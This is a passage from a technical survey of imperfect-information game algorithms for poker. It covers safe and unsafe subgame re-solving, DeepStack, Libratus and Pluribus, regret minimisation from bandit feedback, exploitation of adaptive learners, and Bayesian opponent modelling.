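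They also had to prepare for opponents who make moves that the simulated opponent never would. After such a move, the simulated opponent's reach probability is zero, so the program's regrets there stop changing. They therefore made the simulated players choose at random 1 per cent of the time, which let the program learn a reasonable reply. But if the simulated opponent makes such a move only at random, it does so equally often with strong and weak hands. The program therefore gives the same reply to a real player who makes the move only with strong hands as to one who makes it with any hand.

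Lisý and colleagues compared their algorithm, Online Outcome Sampling, with information-set Monte Carlo tree search, a common method that simulates many continuations from the current information set and favours the moves that have done well. To estimate exploitability, they combined the strategies that each program produced over 500 matches against a random player. In six-card Goofspiel, tree search became more exploitable when it had more time per move, and Online Outcome Sampling was much less exploitable at every time setting. In liar's dice, Online Outcome Sampling kept improving with more time, while tree search gained little beyond 0.4 seconds per move. In a small poker game similar to Leduc hold'em, tree search was less exploitable. Lisý and colleagues suggest that avoiding bad moves matters more than reasoning about hidden cards when time is short.

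Aiming every sample at the current information set removes the convergence guarantee. In liar's dice, this version did not get closer to equilibrium with more time, but in the other two games it produced the least exploitable strategies at very short time limits.

The head-to-head results show that a program converging to equilibrium can fail to exploit weak opponents. In six-card Goofspiel, with 0.1 seconds per move, the tree-search programs played badly from the second seat. Other tree-search programs beat them from the first seat in 63 to 73 per cent of games, but Online Outcome Sampling won only about 50 per cent. From the second seat, it also held the tree-search programs to about 50 per cent. In the 13-card game, with one second per move, it had too little time to get near equilibrium and won only 28 to 35 per cent of games from the first seat.

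### Strategies pieced together from separate searches

Online Outcome Sampling concentrates on a different part of the game tree at each decision, so its searches may converge to different equilibria. In *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games*, Šustr, Schmid and colleagues (2020) showed that the resulting moves may not form an equilibrium when combined.

In their example, the first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A random public signal then puts the second player in one of two information sets, and the second player also chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The second player is safe as long as they choose heads half the time on average across the two signals. Choosing heads after the first signal and tails after the second is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and so is choosing each with equal probability after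 both. But suppose a program follows the first strategy after the first signal, always choosing heads, and the other strategy after the second signal, choosing each with equal probability. It would choose heads three quarters of the time, and an opponent who always chose heads would win an average of 0.5 a game.

The same thing can happen in Kuhn poker. In one equilibrium strategy, the first player never bets and calls with a queen a third of the time. In another, the first player always bets with a king and calls with a queen two thirds of the time. A first player who never bets but calls with a queen two thirds of the time would lose 1/9 of a chip per hand to an opponent who never bluffs, twice the equilibrium loss.

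Šustr and colleagues ran Monte Carlo CFR on the heads-or-tails game once for each signal, with extra samples after that signal. After a million iterations, each run produced a strategy with an exploitability of about 0.001. Combining the runs, by taking the play after each signal from the run that sampled it more, gave a strategy with an exploitability of 0.17. The researchers had chosen starting regrets that made the runs likely to diverge, so the result shows that the problem exists but does not measure how bad it usually is.

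An online algorithm is sound if, against any opponent, it earns on average at least as much as some fixed strategy at or near equilibrium would. The 2015 convergence theorem covers each search separately and does not imply soundness. To be sound, a program must make each search continue the strategy the program has already been playing.

### Unsafe and safe re-solving

Subgame re-solving starts with a blueprint for the whole game and computes a more detailed strategy for the part that remains. Representing everything outside that part is difficult. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use another coin game to explain the options.

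The first player sees the result of a coin toss and can sell the coin or play on. Selling is worth 0.5 if the coin shows heads and −0.5 if it shows tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the result, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. In equilibrium the second player guesses heads a quarter of the time. Playing on is then worth as much as selling, whether the coin shows heads or tails, and the first player averages 0.

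Suppose a poor blueprint has the first player play on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The second player guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits and loses 1. Against this second player, the first player averages 0 by playing on with heads and 0.5 by playing on with tails. The best response is to sell heads and play on with tails, which averages 0.5.

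Unsafe re-solving assumes that the blueprint's range is correct. The range is the probability of each hidden card or coin given the moves so far. Here it gives heads a 60 per cent probability when the second player has to guess, so the search produces a strategy of always guessing heads. The first player can then average 0.75 by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, which makes the new strategy more exploitable than the blueprint.

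Safe re-solving does not assume that the first player follows the blueprint. In the simulated game, the first player can opt out of the subgame whether the coin shows heads or tails, and receive what the best play against the blueprint would earn there, which is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. The blueprint would not let the first player earn more than these amounts in the subgame, so the solution must not either. If the second player never forfeits and guesses heads with probability p, playing on is worth 1 − 2p to the first player with heads and 2p − 1 with tails, so p can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4.

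| Second player's strategy | Probability of guessing heads | Most the first player can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | 0.5 |
| Unsafe re-solving | 1 | 0.75 |
| Safe re-solving, no forfeits | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 0 |

Safe re-solving can't reach the equilibrium here because doing so would raise the value of playing on with heads from 0 to 0.5. That increase would be harmless because the first player can already get 0.5 by selling. Brown and Sandholm's method, reach subgame solving, permits such increases by raising the opt-out payoff for hands with which the opponent could have done better earlier. The search can then concentrate on hands that a sensible opponent might hold.

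They also replaced the value of the best play against the blueprint with an estimate of what the opponent would earn against a much better strategy. This loses the strict guarantee, but they proved for one version that exploitability exceeds the lowest achievable by at most twice the largest error in the estimates. The estimates can be good even when the blueprint is bad. In no-limit flop hold'em, an abstraction 0.02 per cent of the size of the game produced a first-seat strategy that a best response could beat by 112 thousandths of a big blind a hand (mbb). The same abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb for the second player's advantage, close to the true value of 37.

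The table shows exploitability in mbb for a larger version of that game, with blueprints that sort hands after the first public cards into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The method in the last row combines estimated values with the allowance for earlier mistakes and a correction for uncertainty in the estimates.

| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 284 | 165 | 41 |
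| Unsafe re-solving | 66 | 38 | 397 |
| Safe re-solving | 180 | 102 | 23 |
| Estimated values | 49 | 39 | 10 |

Unsafe re-solving did better than the strictly safe method with the two coarser blueprints, but it made the best blueprint almost ten times more exploitable. The risk comes from its assumption about the opponent's range, which is based on how the blueprint's own opponent plays and uses no data about the real one. A program could instead use a model of a particular person, which would let re-solving exploit that person but carry similar risks.

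### DeepStack

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) never stores a strategy for the whole game. It re-solves the current position every time it acts, then discards the solution. Between decisions it keeps only two lists. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each hand given its actions so far. The second gives a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which limits what the opponent can gain by reaching this position.

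DeepStack updates both lists after its own action, using the solution it has just computed. When a public card appears, it switches to the opponent values for that card and removes impossible hands from its range. When the opponent acts, neither list changes, although a bet changes the pot and therefore the position DeepStack solves next. The opponent's likely hands come from the new solution, in which the simulated opponent chooses which hands are worth playing. Moravčík and colleagues describe the resulting strategy as static. It gives the same action probabilities in the same situation, whoever the opponent is.

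DeepStack also had to limit how far ahead it searched. Chess programs do this by assigning a value to positions beyond a certain depth, but a single value per position isn't enough when information is hidden. Brown and Sandholm give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses secretly and the search stops before the second player replies. If the second player is assumed to play the equilibrium, every gesture has a value of 0, so the search may produce a strategy of always playing rock, which a real opponent could beat by switching to paper.

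The value of a position depends on the strategies that lead to it. DeepStack estimates values with a neural network whose inputs are the pot, the public cards and both players' ranges. These inputs make up a public belief, which is what an observer would conclude from knowing both strategies but none of the private cards. The network returns a value for each hand that either player could hold. Because the strategies change on every iteration of CFR, DeepStack has to run the network again each time.

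Moravčík and colleagues took 10 million random situations after the fourth public card, solved each to the end of the hand, and trained a network on the results. They used this network to help solve another million situations after the third public card, then trained a second network on those results. Looking only four actions ahead reduced the search for the first decision from more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes reduced it to about 10⁷, which a single graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

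They proved that if the network's errors are smaller than ε and each search runs for T iterations, exploitability is below

$$k_1 \varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. The proof does not cover the restriction to a few bet sizes. As a practical check, they used local best response, a method that looks for profitable replies on the assumption that nobody will bet again. It could win more than 3,000 mbb from each of several leading programs built on abstraction, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Against DeepStack it lost more than 350 mbb. This method can prove that a strategy has weaknesses but not that it has none.

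### Libratus and its overnight repairs

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built at about the same time, plays the first two betting rounds mostly from a detailed blueprint strategy. From the third round, it re-solves the game to the end of the hand, treating every private hand separately. If the opponent bets an amount missing from its abstraction, Libratus adds that amount and solves again. In smaller games, Brown and Sandholm found that this made its play less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to a size already in the abstraction.

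Re-solving accounted for much of the program's strength. The blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, previously the leading program, by 8 ± 15 mbb, while the full program won by 63 ± 28 mbb. Šustr and colleagues class both DeepStack and Libratus as sound because programs that re-solve safely keep following a single near-equilibrium strategy. The exception was Libratus's first search in the third round of each hand, which used an unsafe method because that method often worked well and needed less stored information.

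Rounding still caused errors in the first two rounds, where Libratus mostly followed its blueprint. During its match against professionals, the program therefore recorded its opponents' first-round bet sizes. Each night it selected several that were common and far from any size in the blueprint, and computed replies to them. By morning it could add the replies that had converged.

The overnight computation repaired Libratus's own strategy without targeting the opponents' weaknesses. Libratus used the professionals' bets to choose which branches to add, then computed its strategy there through self-play. Suppose the blueprint had replies to bets of $100 and $200, and the professionals often bet $150, perhaps because they had noticed that Libratus answered it badly. The simulated opponent was free to decide which hands to bet $150 with and how to continue, so Libratus would have computed the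 same reply whether the professionals were making that bet with their best hands or as a bluff. Libratus also combined the bets of all four opponents, and Brown and Sandholm point out that the repairs work against anyone.

One version came closer to exploiting the opponent. Normally the simulated opponent could choose between the new bet size and a standard one, but in this version it could use only the new size, as if the real opponent always bet that amount. Brown and Sandholm call this riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used the result only against an opponent who chose that size most of the time.

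### Pluribus

With six players, searching to the end of the hand takes too long, and training a network on public beliefs, as DeepStack did, may be impractical. Pluribus instead uses a method from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). A two-player poker program using this method beat earlier leading programs with orders of magnitude less computation. When Pluribus's search reaches its depth limit, the simulated players choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: its blueprint and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. If Pluribus bluffed too often in its search, the simulated opponents could choose the version that calls more.

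Each simulated opponent picks whichever of these four versions earns it the most. The versions resemble familiar types of poker player, but Pluribus does not match them to the people at the table. In the 2018 method, only the opponent had a choice of versions, which made the searching player too cautious. Pluribus therefore gives every player the choice (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*).

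Pluribus uses unsafe search because it tends to perform better in practice. To reduce the risk, it starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round. Pluribus's own earlier actions in the round stay fixed, but the simulated opponents may have played any strategy since the round began, so the program relies on its assumptions about their ranges only up to the start of the round. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on an ordinary server without graphics processors.

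### Results against professionals

All three programs beat professional players by statistically significant margins.

| Match | Professionals | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33, one at a time | 44,852 | 492 | Over 4 standard deviations from zero |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 two-player specialists | 120,000 | 147 | p = 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus, 2019 | 13, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 | p = 0.028 |
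| Five copies of Pluribus, 2019 | 2, one at a time | 10,000 | 32 | p = 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the program were no better than its opponents. The evidence for DeepStack is much stronger with AIVAT, which removes much of the luck by using the program's known action probabilities. With AIVAT, DeepStack's estimated win rate was 486 mbb, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. Only 11 of the 33 players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by statistically significant margins, and its estimated lead of 70 mbb over the eleventh could have been luck.

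The programs can't be ranked by win rate because their opponents and formats differed. DeepStack's opponents came from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker, and Brown and Sandholm note that these players did not specialise in the two-player game. Libratus beat each of its four specialists individually. The Pluribus results are less certain even with AIVAT applied, and the 48 mbb win rate has a standard error of 25 mbb. In the second format, Darren Elias lost 40 mbb (p = 0.033) and Chris Ferguson lost 25 mbb (p = 0.107).

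None of the programs modelled individual opponents. The human players had more opportunity to adapt. In the match with five professionals, each player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could track that player's habits. Libratus made its play less predictable, and so harder to adapt to, by randomly scaling its bets up or down by as much as 8 per cent from one hand to the next, regardless of the opponent.

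Programs of this kind still serve as benchmarks. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers researchers matches against a commercial program that learned through self-play and computes its strategy in real time. The program, which also aims for equilibrium, beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 194 mbb over 150,000 hands in 2022. A new method for search with public beliefs, also from 2026, replaces the opt-out choice with regularisation, which smooths the strategies, and can start a search at any point in the game.

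### Safety with several players

Safe re-solving relies on having only two players, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, show how this fails with three. Suppose a new strategy for the searching player takes 1 from the second player and gives it to the third, leaving the searching player's own payoff unchanged. The second player could have avoided the loss by choosing another action, so now has a reason to change strategy. But the second player still cannot earn more than under the blueprint, so the problem is visible only in the third player's gain, and checking the second player alone would miss it.

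Li and Huang measure safety by the best-response gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. They proved that replacing a blueprint σ⁰ with a re-solved strategy σ¹ changes the gap by a limited amount:

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1) \le \text{Gap}(\sigma^0) + A + \Theta + \sum_q M_q + \varepsilon.$$

Here A is what the searching player could have gained by improving on the blueprint within the subgame, and ε is how much of that gain the search missed. Each $M_q$ is the amount by which opponent q could beat the blueprint's values. Θ allows for changes in the players' total payoff and is zero in poker unless the house takes a fee.

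A program can calculate this limit after each search and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high. Without such a check, re-solving raised the gap beyond a small tolerance in 80 per cent of updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 12 per cent in three-player Leduc hold'em. With the usual opt-out, the figures were 29 and 2 per cent. The check rejected every harmful update but also many harmless ones, accepting 41 per cent of the opt-out updates in Kuhn poker and 86 per cent in Leduc. With six players, the check took 27 seconds and the search took 170 minutes.

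The guarantee is weaker than safety in a two-player game, because a small gap does not limit how much a player can lose when two opponents change strategy at once.

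## Learning online against a real opponent

None of the programs in those matches updated its regrets from the results of hands it played against people. CFR could do so in principle, because its regret guarantee holds for any sequence of opponent strategies. But plain CFR needs the opponent's whole strategy on every iteration, including what the opponent would have done with other cards and after other bets. A player at the table sees only their own cards, the betting, the result and sometimes the opponent's cards at the end. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine they chose.

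### How the opponent's probabilities cancel

Outcome sampling, which follows one hand at a time, gets around this. Suppose a hand ends at z after the player took action a at information set I. The sampled counterfactual value of that action is

$$\tilde v_i(I,a) = \frac{u_i(z)\;\pi_{-i}(z)\;\pi_i(z \mid I,a)}{s_i(z)\;\pi_{-i}(z)} = \frac{u_i(z)\;\pi_i(z \mid I,a)}{s_i(z)}.$$

Here $\pi_i(z \mid I,a)$ is the probability that the player's current strategy makes the player's remaining choices after $a$, and $s_i(z)$ is the probability with which the player actually made all their choices in the hand. The contribution of the opponent and the cards, $\pi_{-i}(z)$, appears in the numerator because it weights counterfactual values, and in the denominator because a real opponent and a real deck produced the hand. Lanctot and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that the two cancel, which leaves only quantities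 the player knows.

For example, suppose the learner plays second in Kuhn poker and calls half the time when it holds a queen and faces a bet. The opponent bets with a fraction b of its jacks and a fraction k of its kings, and the learner knows neither number. The learner calls a jack's bet with probability 1/6 × b × 1/2 and records the two-chip win as 2 ÷ 1/2 = 4. It calls a king's bet with probability 1/6 × k × 1/2 and records −4. The average recorded value is b/3 − k/3, which is what plain CFR would calculate from b and k. If the opponent bluffs more, the learner wins more of its calls, and the regret for calling rises.

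### What low regret is worth

If the learner's total regret after T hands is R, it has won at most R less than the best fixed strategy would have won over those hands. Against an opponent who never changes strategy, the best fixed strategy is a best response. Over a long match, the learner can therefore exploit such an opponent without estimating how they play.

In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested this over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker. Their regret-minimising learner used online mirror descent, an alternative to CFR. One of its opponents played the equilibrium strategy, except that it bluffed with every jack. The equilibrium strategy won nothing extra from this player, although by the payoff formula for Kuhn poker a best response in the first seat earns 1/6 of a chip a hand instead of losing 1/18. The learner lost money at first, caught up with the equilibrium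 strategy once it had explored enough, and then its lead kept growing. The learner lost when it played against the equilibrium strategy itself.

Müller and colleagues also tested a method that starts close to equilibrium and shifts towards the learner's strategy as evidence builds up. It avoided the early losses and later exploited the jack-bluffer about as fast as the learner did.

### The cost of exploration

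The early losses come partly from exploration. Regret matching often gives an action zero probability, and a learner that sees only its own results must sometimes try such an action to find out whether it has become profitable. In Kuhn poker, exploring could mean folding a king to a bet, which loses one chip when calling would win two.

Lanctot and colleagues suggested playing close to the current strategy with some random exploration, and setting the amount of exploration according to the number of hands, which the player would need to know in advance. The amount matters because their regret bound grows with 1/δ, where δ is the smallest sampling probability of any ending. Suppose a player makes four decisions in a hand, each with three actions, and chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. An action that the current strategy never uses then has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 3 = 1/30, and a sequence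 of four such actions has a probability of (1/30)⁴ = 1/810,000, so the player's own part of 1/δ is 810,000. Since average regret falls with the square root of the number of hands, offsetting this factor would take about 650 billion times as many hands.

Cutting exploration from 10 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the share of hands with at least one random choice from 34 per cent to 4 per cent, but it raises the factor to 300⁴, or 8.1 billion.

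In *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) objected that this factor grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and that the 2009 analysis had not counted the losses caused by exploring. In one version of their algorithm, the learner decides at the start of each hand whether to explore or follow CFR for the whole hand. In the example above, exploring in 10 per cent of hands would give every sequence of actions a probability of at least 0.1 ÷ 3⁴ = 1/810. The factor is a thousand times smaller, and far fewer hands contain a random choice.

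Their learner explores less as it gains experience, with a probability proportional to $t^{-1/4}$ on hand t. Over T hands, the loss from exploring and the error from noisy estimates each grow in proportion to $T^{3/4}$. Average regret therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many hands. The guarantee holds with high probability even if the opponent reacts to the learner's earlier play, and the learner can discover the game tree as it plays.

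In self-play tests on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, this algorithm often reached an exploitability two to four times lower than earlier methods that learn without a model of the game. But for these tests, Farina and Sandholm set the learner to play entirely at random for the first 10,000 hands. That does no harm in self-play, where only the final strategy matters, but the learner would lose a lot this way against a real opponent.

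### Faster learning from play

Later algorithms reduced total regret to an amount proportional to √T, so halving the average regret takes only four times as many hands. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) does this with online mirror descent. After each hand, the learner picks the strategy that minimises its estimated losses plus a penalty for moving away from its previous strategy. It only has to change its play at the information sets it visited.

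The learner estimates a loss by dividing the observed loss by the probability of its own choices plus a small constant. If the constant is 0.01, no loss is multiplied by more than 100, however unlikely the choices were. The constant also makes losses from rare actions look smaller than they are, so the learner tends to keep trying those actions without a separate exploration step. The bound holds with high probability even if an adversary picks a new opponent strategy and a new game for every hand.

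Later papers reduced how quickly regret grows with the size of the game. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, adjusted the penalty to account for how much of the tree lies beyond each action. The number of hands needed then grew in proportion to the number of information sets rather than its square. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, removed most of the remaining dependence on the length of a hand. They also proved a lower bound that every algorithm's regret meets or exceeds on at least one game of a given size.

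In the table, H is the most decisions the player can make in a hand, X is the number of the player's information sets, and N is the total number of actions across those sets. In Kuhn poker, X is 6 and N is 12. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Total regret after T hands | Must know the tree in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Farina and Sandholm | $T^{3/4}$, times a factor that depends on the game | No |
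| Kozuno and colleagues | $H\sqrt{XNT}$ | No |
| Balanced mirror descent (Bai and colleagues) | $\sqrt{H^3NT}$ | Yes |
| Balanced FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | $\sqrt{HNT}$ | Yes |
| Adaptive FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | $H\sqrt{NT}$ | No |
| Lower bound (Fiegel and colleagues) | $\sqrt{HNT}$ | – |

FTRL ("follow the regularised leader") is a relative of mirror descent that uses the losses from all past hands at once. If both players use Balanced FTRL, they need about $H(N_1+N_2)/\varepsilon^2$ hands to find an ε-equilibrium, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are their numbers of actions. No algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In Fiegel and colleagues' experiments, however, their two algorithms performed about as well as those of Kozuno and Bai.

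Bai and colleagues also designed Balanced CFR, a version of CFR with a bound of the same size as their mirror descent method's. But they emphasise that the bounded quantity is "not strictly speaking a regret". The algorithm keeps one strategy and plays others to explore, and the bound applies only to the one it keeps. They note that the same is true of the usual guarantees for Monte Carlo CFR. Such a guarantee is enough for finding an equilibrium in self-play, but it doesn't limit what the learner loses to a real opponent while exploring. Farina and Sandholm's guarantee has a slower rate, but it does cover those losses.

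*Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025) models each hand as a path through a network and gives a bound that also covers opponents who react to earlier hands. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (2026) treats a rate of the form $\sqrt{HNT}$ as already achieved and studies how a group of users can learn together while keeping each user's results private.

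Even the best of these rates is far too slow for full-size poker. In limit hold'em, a player has trillions of information sets after merging equivalent suits, so the bound would need on the order of trillions of hands to rule out even the worst possible result, while a lifetime of play is about 61 million. The lower bound describes the hardest game of a given size, and poker may be easier. But these algorithms also learn about each information set separately. They don't use evidence that an opponent bluffs too much in one situation to adjust their play in similar situations, whereas an explicit model of the opponent could.

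### Setting a trap for the learner

Low regret does not make the learner's current strategy safe. Against the Kuhn player who never bluffs, CFR learned to fold every queen to a bet, which a different opponent could exploit by bluffing. An opponent who knows how the learner works might therefore avoid bluffing for a while and then start.

Suppose this opponent plays 1,000 hands from the first seat without bluffing, then begins to bet every jack as well as every king. Suppose also that the learner makes exact CFR updates, so luck has no effect. During the first 1,000 hands, calling with a queen is worse than folding by 1/6 on nearly every hand, so the total regret for calling falls to about −167. Once the bluffing starts, calling is better than folding by 1/3 a hand, but the total takes about 500 hands to get back above zero, and the learner keeps folding its queens until then.

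During those 500 hands, the opponent earns 1/9 of a chip per hand more than the game value, or about 56 chips in all. But never bluffing had cost the opponent 1/18 of a chip per hand over the first 1,000 hands, also about 56 chips, so the trap only breaks even.

This follows from the regret guarantee. An equilibrium strategy is one of the fixed strategies that the learner is compared with, and it earns at least the game value v against anyone. With $\nu^t$ for the opponent's strategy on hand t,

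$$\sum_{t=1}^T u(\sigma^t,\nu^t) \;\ge\; \max_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^T u(\sigma,\nu^t) - R \;\ge\; Tv - R.$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent who knows the learning rule can therefore win at most R more than the game value over the whole match. Bai and colleagues' bound holds even if the opponent sees the learner's current strategy before every hand. When R is proportional to √T, making the match 100 times as long raises this limit 10-fold in total but lowers it to a tenth per hand. In games where both seats are equally good, Müller and colleagues describe the learner as risking a loss proportional to √T for the chance to win an amount proportional to T.

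The learner still missed a chance to earn more with queens. Always folding them and always calling with them would have done equally well over the 1,500 hands, so it had practically no regret at that decision. But folding them for the first 1,000 hands and calling for the next 500 would have earned about 167 chips more. With the CFR+ rule, which resets negative totals to zero, the learner would have started calling after a single exact update.

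Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026), in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*, give a guarantee of this kind for learning from play alone. They compare the learner with any sequence of strategies that divides the match into K stretches and keeps to one strategy within each. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and up to a logarithmic factor, their algorithm's expected regret is at most proportional to

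$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho} + \rho K\right)\sqrt{HNT},$$

where the user sets ρ. The best choice is 1/√K, which makes the regret grow with the square root of K. After each hand, the algorithm mixes a small amount of uniform play into the strategy at the information sets it visited, so that no action becomes too unlikely to recover. For two stretches in 1,500 hands, the uniform share would be about 0.13 per cent. The proof assumes an opponent whose strategies are fixed in advance, so it covers someone who changes style halfway through but not someone who changes in response to the learner.

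Another approach is to make the current strategy itself approach equilibrium. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) studies this for players who see only their own results, and extends its method to games with a tree structure. Approaching equilibrium makes the current strategy safer but less tailored to a weak opponent.

### Opponents who react

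Regret compares what the learner earned with what another strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. But if the learner had played differently, the opponent might have done so too. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what a fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to it from the start.

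Suppose the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time switches permanently to the equilibrium strategy if the learner starts choosing paper more than half the time. A learner that minimises ordinary regret moves towards paper, triggers the switch and earns nothing from then on. Its average regret still goes to zero, because no strategy earns anything against the equilibrium. But if it had divided its choices equally between rock and paper, the opponent would not have switched, and the learner would have kept earning 0.125 a round. Its policy regret is therefore about 0.125 a round.

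In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner in this position misses a profit but still earns close to the game value. In other games an opponent can make the learner worse off than in equilibrium. In the game below, each cell gives the opponent's payoff followed by the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Opponent plays down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

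Playing up always earns the opponent 1 more than playing down. In the only equilibrium, the opponent plays up and earns 2, while the learner plays left and earns 1. But suppose the opponent plays down 51 per cent of the time. Playing right then earns the learner an average of 0.51 a round and playing left earns 0.49, so a learner that minimises regret moves to right. The opponent then earns 0.49 × 4 + 0.51 × 3 = 3.49 a round. The learner earns about half its equilibrium payoff but has no regret, because left would have done slightly worse against the opponent's moves. The opponent gives up 1 each time it plays down in order to steer the learner to right. This can't work for long in a zero-sum game, because anything the opponent gained above the game value would be the learner's loss and would show up as regret.

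Müller and colleagues cite eleven papers on playing against learning algorithms and other adaptive opponents, in settings that include auctions and contracts. They note that almost all of this work concerns games that are not zero-sum. Their proof that a learner can exploit an opponent at almost no risk assumes that the opponent does not react. How far this result extends to adaptive opponents in zero-sum games is still open.

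## Estimating an opponent's strategy from observed hands

A program can build an opponent model, which is an estimate of a particular opponent's strategy, instead of learning about each situation separately. With a good model, it can prepare responses for situations that it has rarely or never seen.

### Missing cards

A poker hand that ends in a fold usually reveals no cards, so the program often sees an action without knowing which information set it came from. If everyone played with their cards face up, the program could just count actions, because the frequency of each action at each decision would approach the opponent's true probability.

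Estimating an opponent's strategy only from hands that reach a showdown gives the wrong answer. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets a king 600 times. The opponent holds a queen in about 300 of those hands, calls with 100 and folds 200. Only the 100 calls reach a showdown, so the opponent seems to call with every queen when the true rate is a third. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that such estimates settle on a wrong value as hands accumulate whenever some actions lead to a showdown more often than others.

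In this example, the program can use the deck's composition to correct the error. The opponent must have been dealt about 300 queens, so it folded the 200 that were not shown. The subtraction works because every call in Kuhn poker ends in a showdown. In longer games, more betting can follow a call, and a later fold by either player hides the card.

The program's own play also limits what it can learn about its opponent. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, the first player never bets, so never learns how the opponent responds to a bet. In large games, most situations are also rare. Southey and colleagues note that a player of Texas hold'em will almost certainly never see the same information set twice.

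### Bayesian inference

In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey and colleagues handle hidden cards by considering every hand the opponent might have held. They start with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible opponent strategy σ. After observing some hands O, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

$$P(\sigma \mid O) \;\propto\; P(\sigma)\prod_{\text{showdowns}}\Big[\prod_i \sigma(b_i \mid D)\Big]\prod_{\text{folds}}\Big[\sum_{D'}\prod_i \sigma(b_i \mid D')\Big].$$

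Here $b_i$ is the opponent's i-th action in a hand and D is the private hand shown at the end. If either player folded, the formula sums the probabilities over every private hand D′ the opponent could have held. The learner's own action probabilities cancel out because they are the same for every σ.

For example, a learner in Kuhn poker plays first against an opponent who always bets a king after a check. The opponent either bluffs with a third of jacks, as in equilibrium, or never bluffs, and the learner initially considers these strategies equally likely. In each of four hands, the learner checks a queen, so the opponent is equally likely to hold the jack or the king.

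| Hand | What the learner sees | Probability if the opponent bluffs | Probability if the opponent never bluffs | Belief that the opponent bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bet; the learner folds | 2/3 | 1/2 | 57% |
| 2 | Bet; the learner calls and sees a king | 1/2 | 1/2 | 57% |
| 3 | Check; the showdown reveals a jack | 1/3 | 1/2 | 47% |
| 4 | Bet; the learner calls and sees a jack | 1/6 | 0 | 100% |

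The first bet is evidence that the opponent is a bluffer, even though the card stays hidden, because a bluffer bets more often. In the second hand, the bet alone would raise the belief that the opponent is a bluffer to 64 per cent, but the king brings it back down, since both kinds of opponent bet every king. The jack in the fourth hand establishes which kind of opponent this is.

Getting that evidence can lose the learner chips. Calling with a queen loses one chip more than folding against an opponent who never bluffs, and does only as well as folding against one who bluffs with a third of jacks. Folding is therefore better until the learner is certain that the opponent bluffs. A learner that always played the best response would have folded in hands 2 and 4, and its belief would have ended at 61 per cent. It could still learn from how often the opponent checks jacks, but more slowly. The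 information can be valuable. If the opponent never bluffs but otherwise plays the equilibrium, a best response earns the first player 1/18 of a chip a hand instead of losing 1/18.

Southey and colleagues compared three ways to use the posterior. A Bayesian best response earns the most on average across all the strategies that remain possible. The second method picks the most probable strategy and plays a best response to it. Thompson sampling draws one strategy at random from the posterior and responds to it for a hand, so the learner tries a wider range of responses.

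Exact calculation was too slow, so they drew 1,000 strategies from the prior before each match and updated only those strategies' probabilities. In Leduc hold'em, the prior treated each information set separately. In Texas hold'em, an expert reduced the opponent's strategy to ten numbers. Five described habits, such as how often the opponent bluffs, folds or bets weakly with a strong hand, and five described what the opponent believes about the learner. One observed bluff could then change the predictions for many situations. Neural networks can learn how behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in others from play against many training opponents.

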